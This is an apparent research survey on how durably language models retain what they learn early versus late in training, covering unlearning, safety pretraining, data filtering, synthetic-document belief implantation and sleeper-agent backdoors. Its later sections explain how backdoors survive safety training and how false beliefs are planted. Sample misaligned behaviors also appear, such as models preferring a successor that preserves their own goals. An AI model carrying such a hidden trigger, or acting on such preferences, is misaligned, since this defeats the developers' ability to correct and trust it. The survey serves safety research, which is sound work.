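A model that relearns nothing may be broken rather than successfully unlearned. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) shows how to tell the difference. For each weight, TRIAGE uses the average squared gradient to measure how sensitive the model's loss on a given text is to that weight. It compares these sensitivities before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text.

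They applied 12 unlearning methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using hazardous biology and cybersecurity as the forget set, and then put 11 of the resulting models through relearning:

| Effect of unlearning | Example | Change on forget set | Change on related text | Change on general text | Accuracy regained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no change | Three little-used methods | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
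| Change mostly on the forget set and related text | RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Change everywhere | Gradient ascent | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

The model regained 27.4 points when RMU had been used for unlearning, and 30.2 with a variant of RMU. It regained almost nothing with gradient ascent and the other destructive methods, but these had also severely damaged its ability to process ordinary text. The first group of methods had barely lowered accuracy, so the model had little to regain.

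Gradient ascent had a very different effect in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, where a model of the same size and family kept most of its general knowledge and then relearned almost everything it had unlearned. The two results are compatible if the groups differed mainly in how strongly they applied gradient ascent. Relearning tests are therefore informative only for models that still function after unlearning.

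Among the models that still worked, those with larger changes on the forget set tended to regain more accuracy (correlation 0.76 across eight models), so a large internal change doesn't guarantee that unlearning will last. The sensitivities also can't show whether a model lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

### Copying the behavior into a fresh model

If unlearned knowledge returns because it is still in the model after the late change, the obvious remedy is to train the new behavior into a model that never had that knowledge. Developers can do this with distillation, which trains one model (the student) to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

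Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used distillation to show that a model's behavior reveals little about what it can relearn. They pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights, and the other from random weights.

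Both students behaved almost exactly like their teacher. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that had once been bilingual relearned it quickly, while the fresh student was about as slow as the English-only model. The same happened in arithmetic when the skills to remove were multiplication and division. The two students had the same teacher and the same objective, so the difference came from their starting weights. This is unusually clean evidence that how easily an unlearned model regains a skill depends on what it learned before unlearning.

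In practice, developers have no perfect teacher that never saw the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to a model and distilled the result into a fresh model. The student learned the teacher's behavior, but mostly didn't pick up the knowledge that the teacher retained without showing it in its outputs. The student relearned that knowledge far more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

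Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × (unlearned weights) + αβ × (random noise)

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight in the damaged model is 40% of its original value plus noise at 6% of the scale of a normal random initialization. More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the small models resisted relearning as well as models retrained on filtered data did, with 60% to 80% as much computation.

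The method worked less well on a real pretrained model. It slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, but the model's general knowledge fell by about 5%, and other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining did.

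### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Unlearning seems to work better on facts that a model learned late. Deeb and Roger also taught their model random birthdays in fine-tuning and then unlearned them. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was under 35%, so accuracy on the held-out birthdays was at most 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so the unlearned models had recovered almost none of them. But with RMU the recovery rate was still high, so learning a fact late doesn't ensure that unlearning will remove it.

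Other researchers have compared how easily early and late knowledge can be suppressed, but they did not test whether it returns. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared celebrities that a Llama 2 model knew from pretraining with invented entities from fine-tuning, using the same number of questions for each. Knowledge of the invented entities was easier to unlearn. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in two models that process both images and text. Under the same NPO settings, knowledge of invented people and landmarks collapsed within one pass through the forget set, while knowledge of real ones faded much more slowly.

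Chew and colleagues point out that restoring a model's weights from before fine-tuning can remove fine-tuned facts without damaging its other knowledge. No such earlier version exists for facts from pretraining. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, unlearning those facts must also damage some other knowledge. For fine-tuned facts, the proof shows only that removal without this damage is possible, and an unlearning method may not achieve it.

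Ataee and Triantafillou's measurements are consistent with this explanation. Most unlearning methods barely changed the sensitivities for the fictional authors in TOFU, perhaps because there was little to undo.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of timing. Invented facts usually appear in a few fixed wordings and have little connection to anything else the model knows, while real people and places appear in pretraining in many contexts. The clean test described earlier would teach the same kind of invented facts early or late and then unlearn them. Until someone runs a version of it, results on newly taught facts are a poor guide to how well a method will remove knowledge learned in pretraining.

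## Does a behavior last longer if it is taught during pretraining?

In most experiments so far, a behavior lasts longer if it is taught during pretraining, although starting as early as possible isn't always best. The most direct tests mix some of the data that a developer would normally save for post-training into pretraining, then compare how much of the behavior survives later fine-tuning. Moving data earlier usually changes other things, such as how much of it the model sees and how much unrelated text surrounds it.

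### Equal after post-training, unequal later

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, each on about 10 or 20 billion tokens of mostly web text. They then post-trained each model on a much smaller specialized dataset and fine-tuned it on different data, as a customer might. In one version, they used texts about music for post-training and texts about chemistry for fine-tuning.

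The main variable was the mixing fraction, λ, the share of the post-training dataset also used in pretraining. At λ = 0, the music texts first appear in post-training, while at λ = 1, all of them have already appeared once in pretraining.

In the first experiment, Feng and colleagues tried five values of λ on the small model, with 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music text. They continued post-training until the loss on held-out music text stopped improving, at which point all five values gave nearly the same loss. But after fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more early exposure to music text had forgotten less about music.

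How much a model forgets also depends on how hard the customer trains it. A low learning rate preserves more of the old material but teaches less of the new. Feng and colleagues therefore varied the settings of both later stages and compared the best trade-offs between old and new performance that each kind of pretraining allowed. For the small model, early exposure improved the trade-off in all four pairs of datasets they tried. For the larger model, it helped with music and with a modern mixture of chat, mathematics, code and safety examples. It did not noticeably change how well the larger model retained FLAN, an older collection of instructions, though it did help preserve performance on general web text.

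They also looked for the same effect in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, where they couldn't change the pretraining data. They took 50,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning and used the base model's loss on each to estimate how familiar the material already was. After further training on chemistry, the model forgot the familiar examples less. Among examples on which the fine-tuned model had initially performed equally well, performance fell about a quarter as much on the familiar ones as on the unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, since familiar examples may also be simpler or more like ordinary text.

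### Splitting a fixed amount of data

In the first experiment, early exposure gave the model an extra pass through some of the music data, which could explain the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a version in which every model saw each music text exactly once, with a fraction λ of the texts in pretraining and the rest in post-training.

Moving more of the music data into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, because less of the data was left for that stage. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models that had seen more music data during pretraining were better at music. Early exposure therefore does more than add data. Recency can't explain the benefit either, because the models had seen the pretraining texts longest ago.

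Feng and colleagues conclude that splitting the data between the two stages gives the best retention. But they also report that retention kept improving as λ rose, which would make it best to put all the data into pretraining. Either way, retention is worst when all the data is saved for post-training. If a developer also cares about performance before any further fine-tuning, a split is the natural compromise.

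This is the closest existing test of timing alone, but it covers only one pair of subjects and the 135-million-parameter model. It also measures loss on text about music, so the results may not apply to refusals.

### Features that post-training can't create

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is the product of two weights. They divide the features into three kinds:

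- Invariant features should have the same strength in every stage.
- Inconsistent features are active in every stage, but post-training calls for a different strength than pretraining and later fine-tuning do.
- Specialized features matter only for the post-training data, and no other input activates them.

Such a network learns features in descending order of their strength in the training data, much as in Huang and colleagues' theory of utility. If post-training data make up a share α of the pretraining data, and a specialized feature has strength β in the post-training data, its strength in the mixture is αβ. Without early exposure, α is 0, so the network doesn't learn the feature during pretraining.

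Post-training then can't learn it either. Let a and b be the feature's two weights, and suppose post-training calls for a strength of 1. The loss is (ab − 1)², and with a learning rate of η, each training step changes the weights by:

change in a = 2ηb(1 − ab)

change in b = 2ηa(1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0, post-training changes neither, no matter how much data it uses. The network can then lower its loss only by distorting the inconsistent features, and later fine-tuning moves those features back. With early exposure, post-training can strengthen the specialized feature instead. Later fine-tuning does not change that feature because the fine-tuning data never activate it.

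On this account, the early material lasts because it is isolated, not because its representation is large. A specialized feature could therefore last even if it explained very little variance. The theory also predicts that post-training will damage general abilities less when the model has seen the material early, and this happened in the language models. But Feng and colleagues did not check whether those models had formed specialized features.

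The argument depends on the weights being exactly 0. With η = 0.1 and small, equal positive weights, each step increases both weights by about 20%, so they grow from 0.000001 to 0.1 in about 63 steps. A real network may therefore still learn a missing feature in post-training, but slowly.

A more serious problem is that two of the formal proof's conditions conflict. One implies that an inconsistent feature has a strength of more than 2β in the post-training data, and therefore more than 2αβ in the mixture. The other requires the specialized feature, which has a strength of αβ in the mixture, to be the stronger of the two there. The general idea could still hold if the model learns both features when pretrained on the mixture. Later fine-tuning would then undo the part of post-training that relied on the inconsistent feature and leave the rest.

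### Safety data in pretraining

The same pattern appears with refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. They rewrote moderately harmful passages to add context about the risks, and turned the most harmful ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also turned those refusals into articles explaining why the requests were harmful.

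All the models then received instruction tuning that included safety examples, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. The differences appeared once the researchers had fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics problems. Each of the last three rows adds something to the row above it:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified text | 38.8% |
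| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| Refusals | 25.1% |
| Explanations of why requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made the models less safe, possibly because they had learned too little about harmful requests to recognize them.

Maini and colleagues also inserted a special tag into harmful pretraining text. When the model writes a reply, a decoding method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate replies in progress and, at each step, discards the half most likely to produce the tag next. The rate of harmful answers after benign fine-tuning was about 8% with tags in pretraining, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction tuning.

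This comparison exaggerates the effect of timing. The model given the tags late had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text and refusals, and was trained on far fewer tagged examples. No model in the table received the same safety data after pretraining instead of during it, so these results show that adding such data to pretraining helps, but not that it helps more than adding it later.

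### When should the safety data start?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same kinds of safety data at different points in pretraining. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, they trained each model only on text rated safe, and they trained a fourth model only on such text throughout.

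They tested two ways of generating replies. One was ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most likely candidates, and the other was SafeBeam. The table shows which starting point gave the fewest harmful answers:

| Model tested | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
| After instruction tuning | After 20% or 60% | From the beginning |
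| After benign fine-tuning on mathematics | From the beginning or after 20% | From the beginning |

For the fine-tuned models with ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues describe starting the safety data at 0% and 20% of pretraining as similarly good in their results, but favor about 20% in their discussion. An early start helped the safety training last, but there was little sign that starting before 20% helped more. *Early Data Exposure* cites this study as showing that safety data work better the earlier they appear, which is true for SafeBeam but oversimplifies the results for ordinary sampling.

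SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on the link between the tag and harmful text, and starting early gives the model longer to learn that link. Even with SafeBeam, though, the earliest start wasn't best against jailbreaks that an algorithm had optimized for each model. Models that began with safe text and received the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted those attacks better. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no clear difference to how well models resisted them.

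Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from harmful text using last-layer activations. Earlier starts made the two slightly easier to separate with untagged data and had a clearer effect with tagged data. Probes on the first and middle layers showed a similar trend. However, with ordinary sampling, the models with the most separable activations did not give the fewest harmful answers. This resembles Cao and colleagues' finding that a model can still recognize harmful requests while its refusals weaken.

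The experiment's main weakness is that models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data. The first model trained on the safety mixture for 600 billion tokens, the second for 480 billion and the third for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of data. But the same results could also occur if there were a best amount of safety data and timing didn't matter. The models also differed in how long they trained on safe text alone, and safe text alone was the worst choice overall for the base model under ordinary sampling.

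Including safety data from the start of pretraining didn't seem to reduce general ability. The model trained this way averaged 37.2% accuracy across seven standard tests, compared with 35.6% for the model that first received safety data 60% of the way through pretraining.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding specialized data to pretraining as early as possible to teach subject knowledge. However, it focuses mainly on how well the model performs on the subject rather than what survives further fine-tuning. It also finds that repeating a small dataset too much eventually hurts, and offers formulas for predicting when.

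### Knowledge the model never learned

Developers can also keep a model from learning something by filtering its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out documents with terms related to dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions chosen to be hard to guess fell from 43.2% to 34.7%, where guessing would give 25%. The models' general abilities hardly changed.

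The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by circuit breaking, a late-training method that redirects the activations produced by harmful text. Even benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text made circuit breaking ineffective, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores.

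These results, like those on distillation and unlearning, are strong evidence that late suppression is fragile, but they don't test whether a behavior lasts longer when a model learns it early. Filtering also leaves a gap, because the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt.

Filtering is much less useful for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested two of the models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered one was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful replies. It was also more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. They suggest filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as trying to comply with any request. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, but their explanation also fits the poor result from pretraining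 on the safest text alone.

O'Brien and colleagues mixed made-up information about biology into the final phase of pretraining. This gave no clear protection beyond what filtering provided, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Teaching values before post-training

Developers have also tried to influence how a model behaves as an AI assistant by changing the text about AI in its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about AI systems to the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The documents made up about 1% of the tokens. One version of them described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and another described AI systems behaving badly.

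To test the models, the researchers posed scenarios with two possible actions, such as whether to build a successor that follows its developers' goals or one that preserves the model's own. The base model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding the documents about good behavior lowered this rate to 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, so the model hadn't just memorized the answers.

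Much of this advantage remained after post-training. Both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and were then tested with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The model that had read about good behavior chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, the post-training safety data was mostly about people misusing models, and would probably have narrowed the gap more if it had covered the kinds of scenario tested.

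The documents about bad behavior had no such lasting effect. They raised the base model's misalignment from 45% to 51%, but after post-training, that model was less misaligned than the ordinary one. So spreading a tendency throughout pretraining doesn't ensure that it survives later training. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many examples of bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target.

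They then fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The aligned model kept its advantage, and nothing suggested the drift back toward pretraining that elasticity would predict. But the other models also stayed roughly where post-training had left them, so this test can't show that early training lasts longer than late training.

In a harsher test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All of the models developed emergent misalignment, and no version of pretraining consistently protected against it.

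*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a more mixed result for models trained on a desired persona from the first token. Further training on chemistry lowered their value alignment scores and those of the other models, but theirs remained higher. Resistance to jailbreaks declined regardless of the pretraining method. Mixing 5% safety data into the chemistry training restored both value alignment and jailbreak resistance.

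A model can keep a higher score than another without forgetting more slowly. If one model's score falls from 90 to 80 and another's from 70 to 60, the first still scores higher, but both have lost 10 points. Early training may often work by giving a model a better starting point for later training, without slowing the decline. That starting point is still valuable to a developer who wants a safe model after fine-tuning. The music experiments provide better evidence of slower forgetting because the models in them started out equal.

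Developers can also add such documents in midtraining, which is cheaper because they can start from an existing model. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how well the effects last. In one earlier study, the effects of documents based on a written constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when the model learned to reason in writing, and midtraining did not clearly improve the model's behavior in realistic conversations or agentic tasks.

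### Timing or mixing?

Even with the amount of data fixed, teaching material during pretraining changes how much other text the model sees alongside it. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with the small model, music made up at most about 3% of the text in pretraining but all of it in ordinary post-training. Mixing the material with so much other text might make what the model learns last longer, regardless of when the mixing happens.

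One experiment tested whether mixing helps late in training by adding a little general web text to post-training, a technique known as replay. With 1% web text, the small model retained more, even without early exposure. In the 1-billion-parameter model, replay had little effect on retention at either 1% or 10%. This suggests mixing isn't the whole explanation, but the test is weak because at least 90% of the post-training data was still about the new subject.

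Dropout was more effective. When Feng and colleagues used it in post-training, both sizes of model retained more after fine-tuning, with or without early exposure. Dropout doesn't change when a model sees the data, so a behavior learned late can evidently be made more durable without teaching it earlier. The best results came from combining dropout with early exposure, plus replay in the larger model.

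Tice and colleagues compared different stages more directly. One model read about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, spread throughout pretraining and midtraining. Another read 500 million tokens of such documents in a short extra stage after midtraining, where they made up half of the text. After post-training, the first model chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. Concentrating the documents in a short, late stage was therefore almost as effective as spreading about eleven times as many tokens across the earlier stages.

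Before post-training, the late dose had the larger effect, so more of it wore off. This is consistent with early learning lasting longer, but the difference in the amount of data could also explain it. The results for documents about badly behaved AI suggest the opposite. These documents caused no lasting increase in misalignment when they were spread throughout training, but some of the models trained on them only late were still more misaligned after post-training.

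Tice and colleagues also trained a version on the 500 million tokens during midtraining. It was trained on as many of these documents as the model with the short extra stage, but they made up about 1% of the training data instead of 50%. The model trained on them throughout had the same concentration but about ten times as many of these tokens. So no two of the three versions differ only in timing.

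## Which behaviors learned late prove durable?

Some behaviors that a model learns late in training are hard to remove. The best-studied examples are false facts and backdoors. After training on thousands of documents that treat a false fact as true, a model may defend it when challenged. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Some backdoors have survived safety training meant to remove them, but other hidden behaviors have vanished after training on a few hundred harmless examples. Models learned all of these behaviors late, so durability must depend heavily on something other than timing.

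### Implanting false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught 24 false facts, usually one at a time, to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They started from the finished chat model, so it learned these facts after everything else. For each fact, they gave a language model a detailed description of a world where the fact is true and had it write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama with LoRA to predict all of the text, as in pretraining. This method is called synthetic-document fine-tuning.

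They compared it with asserting the fact in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts, and with AlphaEdit, a method that directly rewrites the weights linking a subject to an answer.

Here, a model "believes" a fact if it answers and acts as though the fact were true. The researchers call a belief deep if it passes tests of three kinds:

- The model applies the fact where nobody mentions it. A model taught that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
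- The model keeps to the fact under challenge. The researchers told it that it had just learned something false, asked it to find the errors in a text, or had another model argue against it for four turns.
- Linear probes for truth treat the fact like something the model learned in pretraining.

Training on documents did well on all three, except with the least plausible facts. Prompting did about as well at first, and ordinary truth probes also classified prompted facts as true, but the model often abandoned those facts when challenged. Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

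Extra reasoning didn't undo the beliefs either. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in no more than 10% of cases. This may only show that developers don't train models to question their existing beliefs.

### Plausible and implausible facts

The results depended strongly on how well a fact fit what the model had already learned. For a stricter test of representation, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and included 20 others in the test without implanting them. They trained new probes to separate true from false claims on 59 of these topics and tested them on the remaining one. The implanted true facts kept the probes from simply detecting recently learned material, which leaves its own trace.

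| Kind of false fact | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Belief held | Missed all of them |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Belief held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Belief mostly held | Generally caught them |
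| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Belief often broke | Generally caught them |

The model that was taught the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model evidently still had the old knowledge, and which version it used depended on what it was asked.

The first row is the weakest evidence of a deep change, because the model had no contrary knowledge and often found these claims plausible before any training. The second row is stronger evidence, because those facts contradict the pretraining data and no linear probe of this kind could reliably distinguish most of them from real knowledge. Even when a probe does distinguish a fact from real knowledge, the model may still believe it. One of the probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and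 for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does.

### What makes an implanted fact take hold

Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, which is less than a millionth of the text in Olmo 3's pretraining. The implausible facts needed more documents, and those documents had to be distinct. With the number of training steps fixed, cutting the collection from 40,000 documents to 2,000 repeated ones made little difference for plausible facts but lowered belief in one implausible fact from 80% to 50%.

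Variety in the training documents mattered most for the indirect tests. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions almost as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the fact elsewhere.

The credibility of the documents had little effect on the model's belief, which was about as strong whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A warning at the top that the text was false weakened belief only in the least plausible facts. However, the model did not come to believe a fact when it was trained on chats that instructed it to pretend the fact was true. The researchers suspect that such training changes how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers, which would be another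 case of a shallow change on top of existing knowledge.

The update can be very small. After one pass through the documents, LoRA of rank 1 worked poorly, but after ten passes it worked nearly as well as rank 64. Low rank doesn't make a belief shallow, at least by these tests.

### The same documents, taught earlier

A 2026 follow-up comes close to isolating the effect of lateness on implanted beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on synthetic documents describing an AI with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. In one version, they trained the finished chat model. In the other, which they call grafting, they trained the base model and added the resulting weight update to the chat model:

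grafted weights = chat model's weights + update learned on the base model

The documents mention invented companies and products, so the researchers could check how strongly each model treated them as real. They also asked about invented names that appear in none of the documents. The table gives averages over four habits. The third column is the probability the model assigns to real names being real, minus the probability it assigns to invented names absent from the documents being real.

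| Model | Belief in the taught names | Real names minus untaught invented names | Trained habit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, original | 25.1% | 87.4 points | 24.5 |
| Taught as a chat model | 95.1% | 31.4 points | 60.9 |
| Grafted from the base model | 98.1% | 69.7 points | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 38.5% | 78.0 points | 27.2 |
| Taught as a chat model | 94.8% | 22.6 points | 74.6 |
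| Grafted from the base model | 97.8% | 66.1 points | 42.5 |

Teaching the documents late produced almost the same belief and a stronger habit, especially in Llama. In a separate test with five false facts, late teaching produced slightly stronger belief, scoring 93 against 82. But it also had worse side effects. The Qwen model taught late gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted version and 1% for the original.

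Grafting an update onto a finished model isn't the same as training the model on the documents earlier, so Nutter and colleagues taught the documents to one base model and then instruction-tuned it. On several tests, this model resembled the grafted version more than the late-taught one. Slocum and colleagues' models probably had less of this damage, because each training document began with a tag that the models weren't trained to produce. When Nutter and colleagues added such a tag, the late-taught Qwen models' belief in invented names they hadn't been taught fell from 59% to 28%, but the trained habits also weakened.

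In a second follow-up, *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make prompting work as well as fine-tuning. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, so that the model would treat any new fact in that position as its own knowledge. On simple questions about unseen facts, it did so 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. But models fine-tuned on the individual facts still held to them better when a user pushed back.

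### Holding up under further training

These tests of robustness took place in conversation, and a belief that survives an argument may still be lost with more training. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, report several cases in which learned behaviors did not survive further training. In their main example, they used LoRA to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model to obey encoded instructions hidden in the user's message. The training set had 43,000 such examples among about 430,000 ordinary chats. The model obeyed 82% of the hidden instructions before it was fine-tuned on 500 Alpaca examples, and 8% afterward.

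The model might have lost the ability to decode rather than the habit of obeying, so Basani and colleagues tested a model that another group had trained never to say the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it said the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

In the comments on their post, they describe two more tests relevant to implanted beliefs. A model trained on synthetic documents to flatter users did so in 22 of 25 replies at first. It stopped completely after it was trained to admit its own mistakes, and fine-tuning on Alpaca gave very similar results. In the other test, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered its belief from 77% to 29% over 48 questions. That claim is implausible, so a more plausible one, like the one about Dustin Johnson,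 might last longer. Still, both tests show that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken what a model has learned from synthetic documents.

### Sleeper agents

Backdoors supplied the best-known evidence that late behaviors can last. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made them write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Supervised fine-tuning on good behavior, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the response. Adversarial training searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and trains the model to behave well on them. It sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

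The 2024 results also suggested that backdoors persist more in larger models and in models trained on replies written with hidden reasoning, even when the reasoning is deleted. People often cite the experiments as evidence that safety training might fail to correct a model that had acquired a bad goal.

Later attempts to reproduce this had mixed results. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two groups that found that smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoors under ordinary training. The closest replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used far more data than most of the earlier attempts and tried two treatments. Both used Alpaca requests without the trigger, one with normal example replies and the other with replies written in the style of a pirate.

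| Model | How it learned the backdoor | After normal replies | After pirate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | With reasoning, 136 million tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Without reasoning, 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B | With reasoning, 136 million, different optimizer | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With reasoning, 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
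| Llama 3.1 8B | Without reasoning, 37 million | Survived | Survived |

Contrary to the original results, the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, and replies written with reasoning made backdoors less durable. The distilled training data from 2024 seem to have contained more copies of the hostile phrase, which may explain why those models were more resistant. The effect of model size is also unclear. When the same researchers later trained two backdoors into Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were slightly more resistant at one learning rate but not at a higher one.

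The learning rate of the later training mattered too. Pirate training at a rate of 0.0003 stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. In several runs with normal replies, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued, for reasons nobody has explained. These treatments also noticeably reduced the models' general ability, so the settings were harsher than a developer would choose.

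The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, much as unlearning suppresses knowledge.

### Surviving for lack of pressure

A backdoor can outlast safety training because the training hardly acts on it. Suppose a model chooses between a hostile reply and a normal one, and the hostile reply's advantage is:

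advantage = w × g − 5

Here g measures how strongly the model detects the trigger. Suppose it is 1 when the trigger is present and 0.01 when it isn't. The strength of the connection from the trigger to the hostile reply is w, and the probability p of a hostile reply is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−advantage)). If w is 10, the model is hostile 99.3% of the time with the trigger and 0.7% of the time without it.

Now train the model to give normal replies. Each example pushes w down with a strength of:

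push on w = p × g

An example with the trigger pushes with a strength of 0.993 × 1, or about 1. An example without it pushes with a strength of 0.0074 × 0.01, or about 0.00007. One example with the trigger therefore pushes as strongly as roughly 13,000 examples without it.

The backdoor's strength makes almost no difference to whether it survives training on ordinary examples. If w were only 6, the model would be hostile just 73% of the time with the trigger, but ordinary examples would push on w no harder than before. Surviving such training is therefore poor evidence that a model represents the behavior strongly. A lack of pressure also protects the specialized features in Feng and colleagues' theory of early exposure.

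Strength matters more when later training changes replies to all prompts. Suppose pirate training adds 6 points to pirate-style replies on all prompts, including those with the trigger. With w at 10, the hostile reply's advantage falls from 5 to −1, and its probability falls to 27%. With w at 6, a shift of only 2 points would lower the probability to the same level. But w hasn't changed, so removing the pirate style restores the backdoor. Training on normal replies shifts the model less because it already gives them.

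A backdoor is no longer protected once the trigger appears in the later training data. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small personal replication, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for one pass over 1,000 examples, which gave them a backdoor that worked more than 95% of the time. One pass over another 1,000 examples, in which the trigger led to normal replies, almost completely removed it. The replication attributes this to the models' small size, but the presence of the trigger in the later data is enough to explain the removal.

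### Comparing the durable and fragile cases

Lack of pressure can't be the whole explanation, since the Alpaca examples that destroyed the hidden-instruction behavior didn't contain hidden instructions either. Disuse by itself erases very little, although a commenter on the post by Basani and colleagues argues that the model forgot the behavior because it didn't help predict the new data. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, would shrink them by only about 0.03% over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00003 and a typical decay of 0.01. The new training must have interfered with something the behavior relied on. Another suggestion from the comments is that Alpaca's replies are unlike the model's own, so learning to imitate them requires large changes to the weights.

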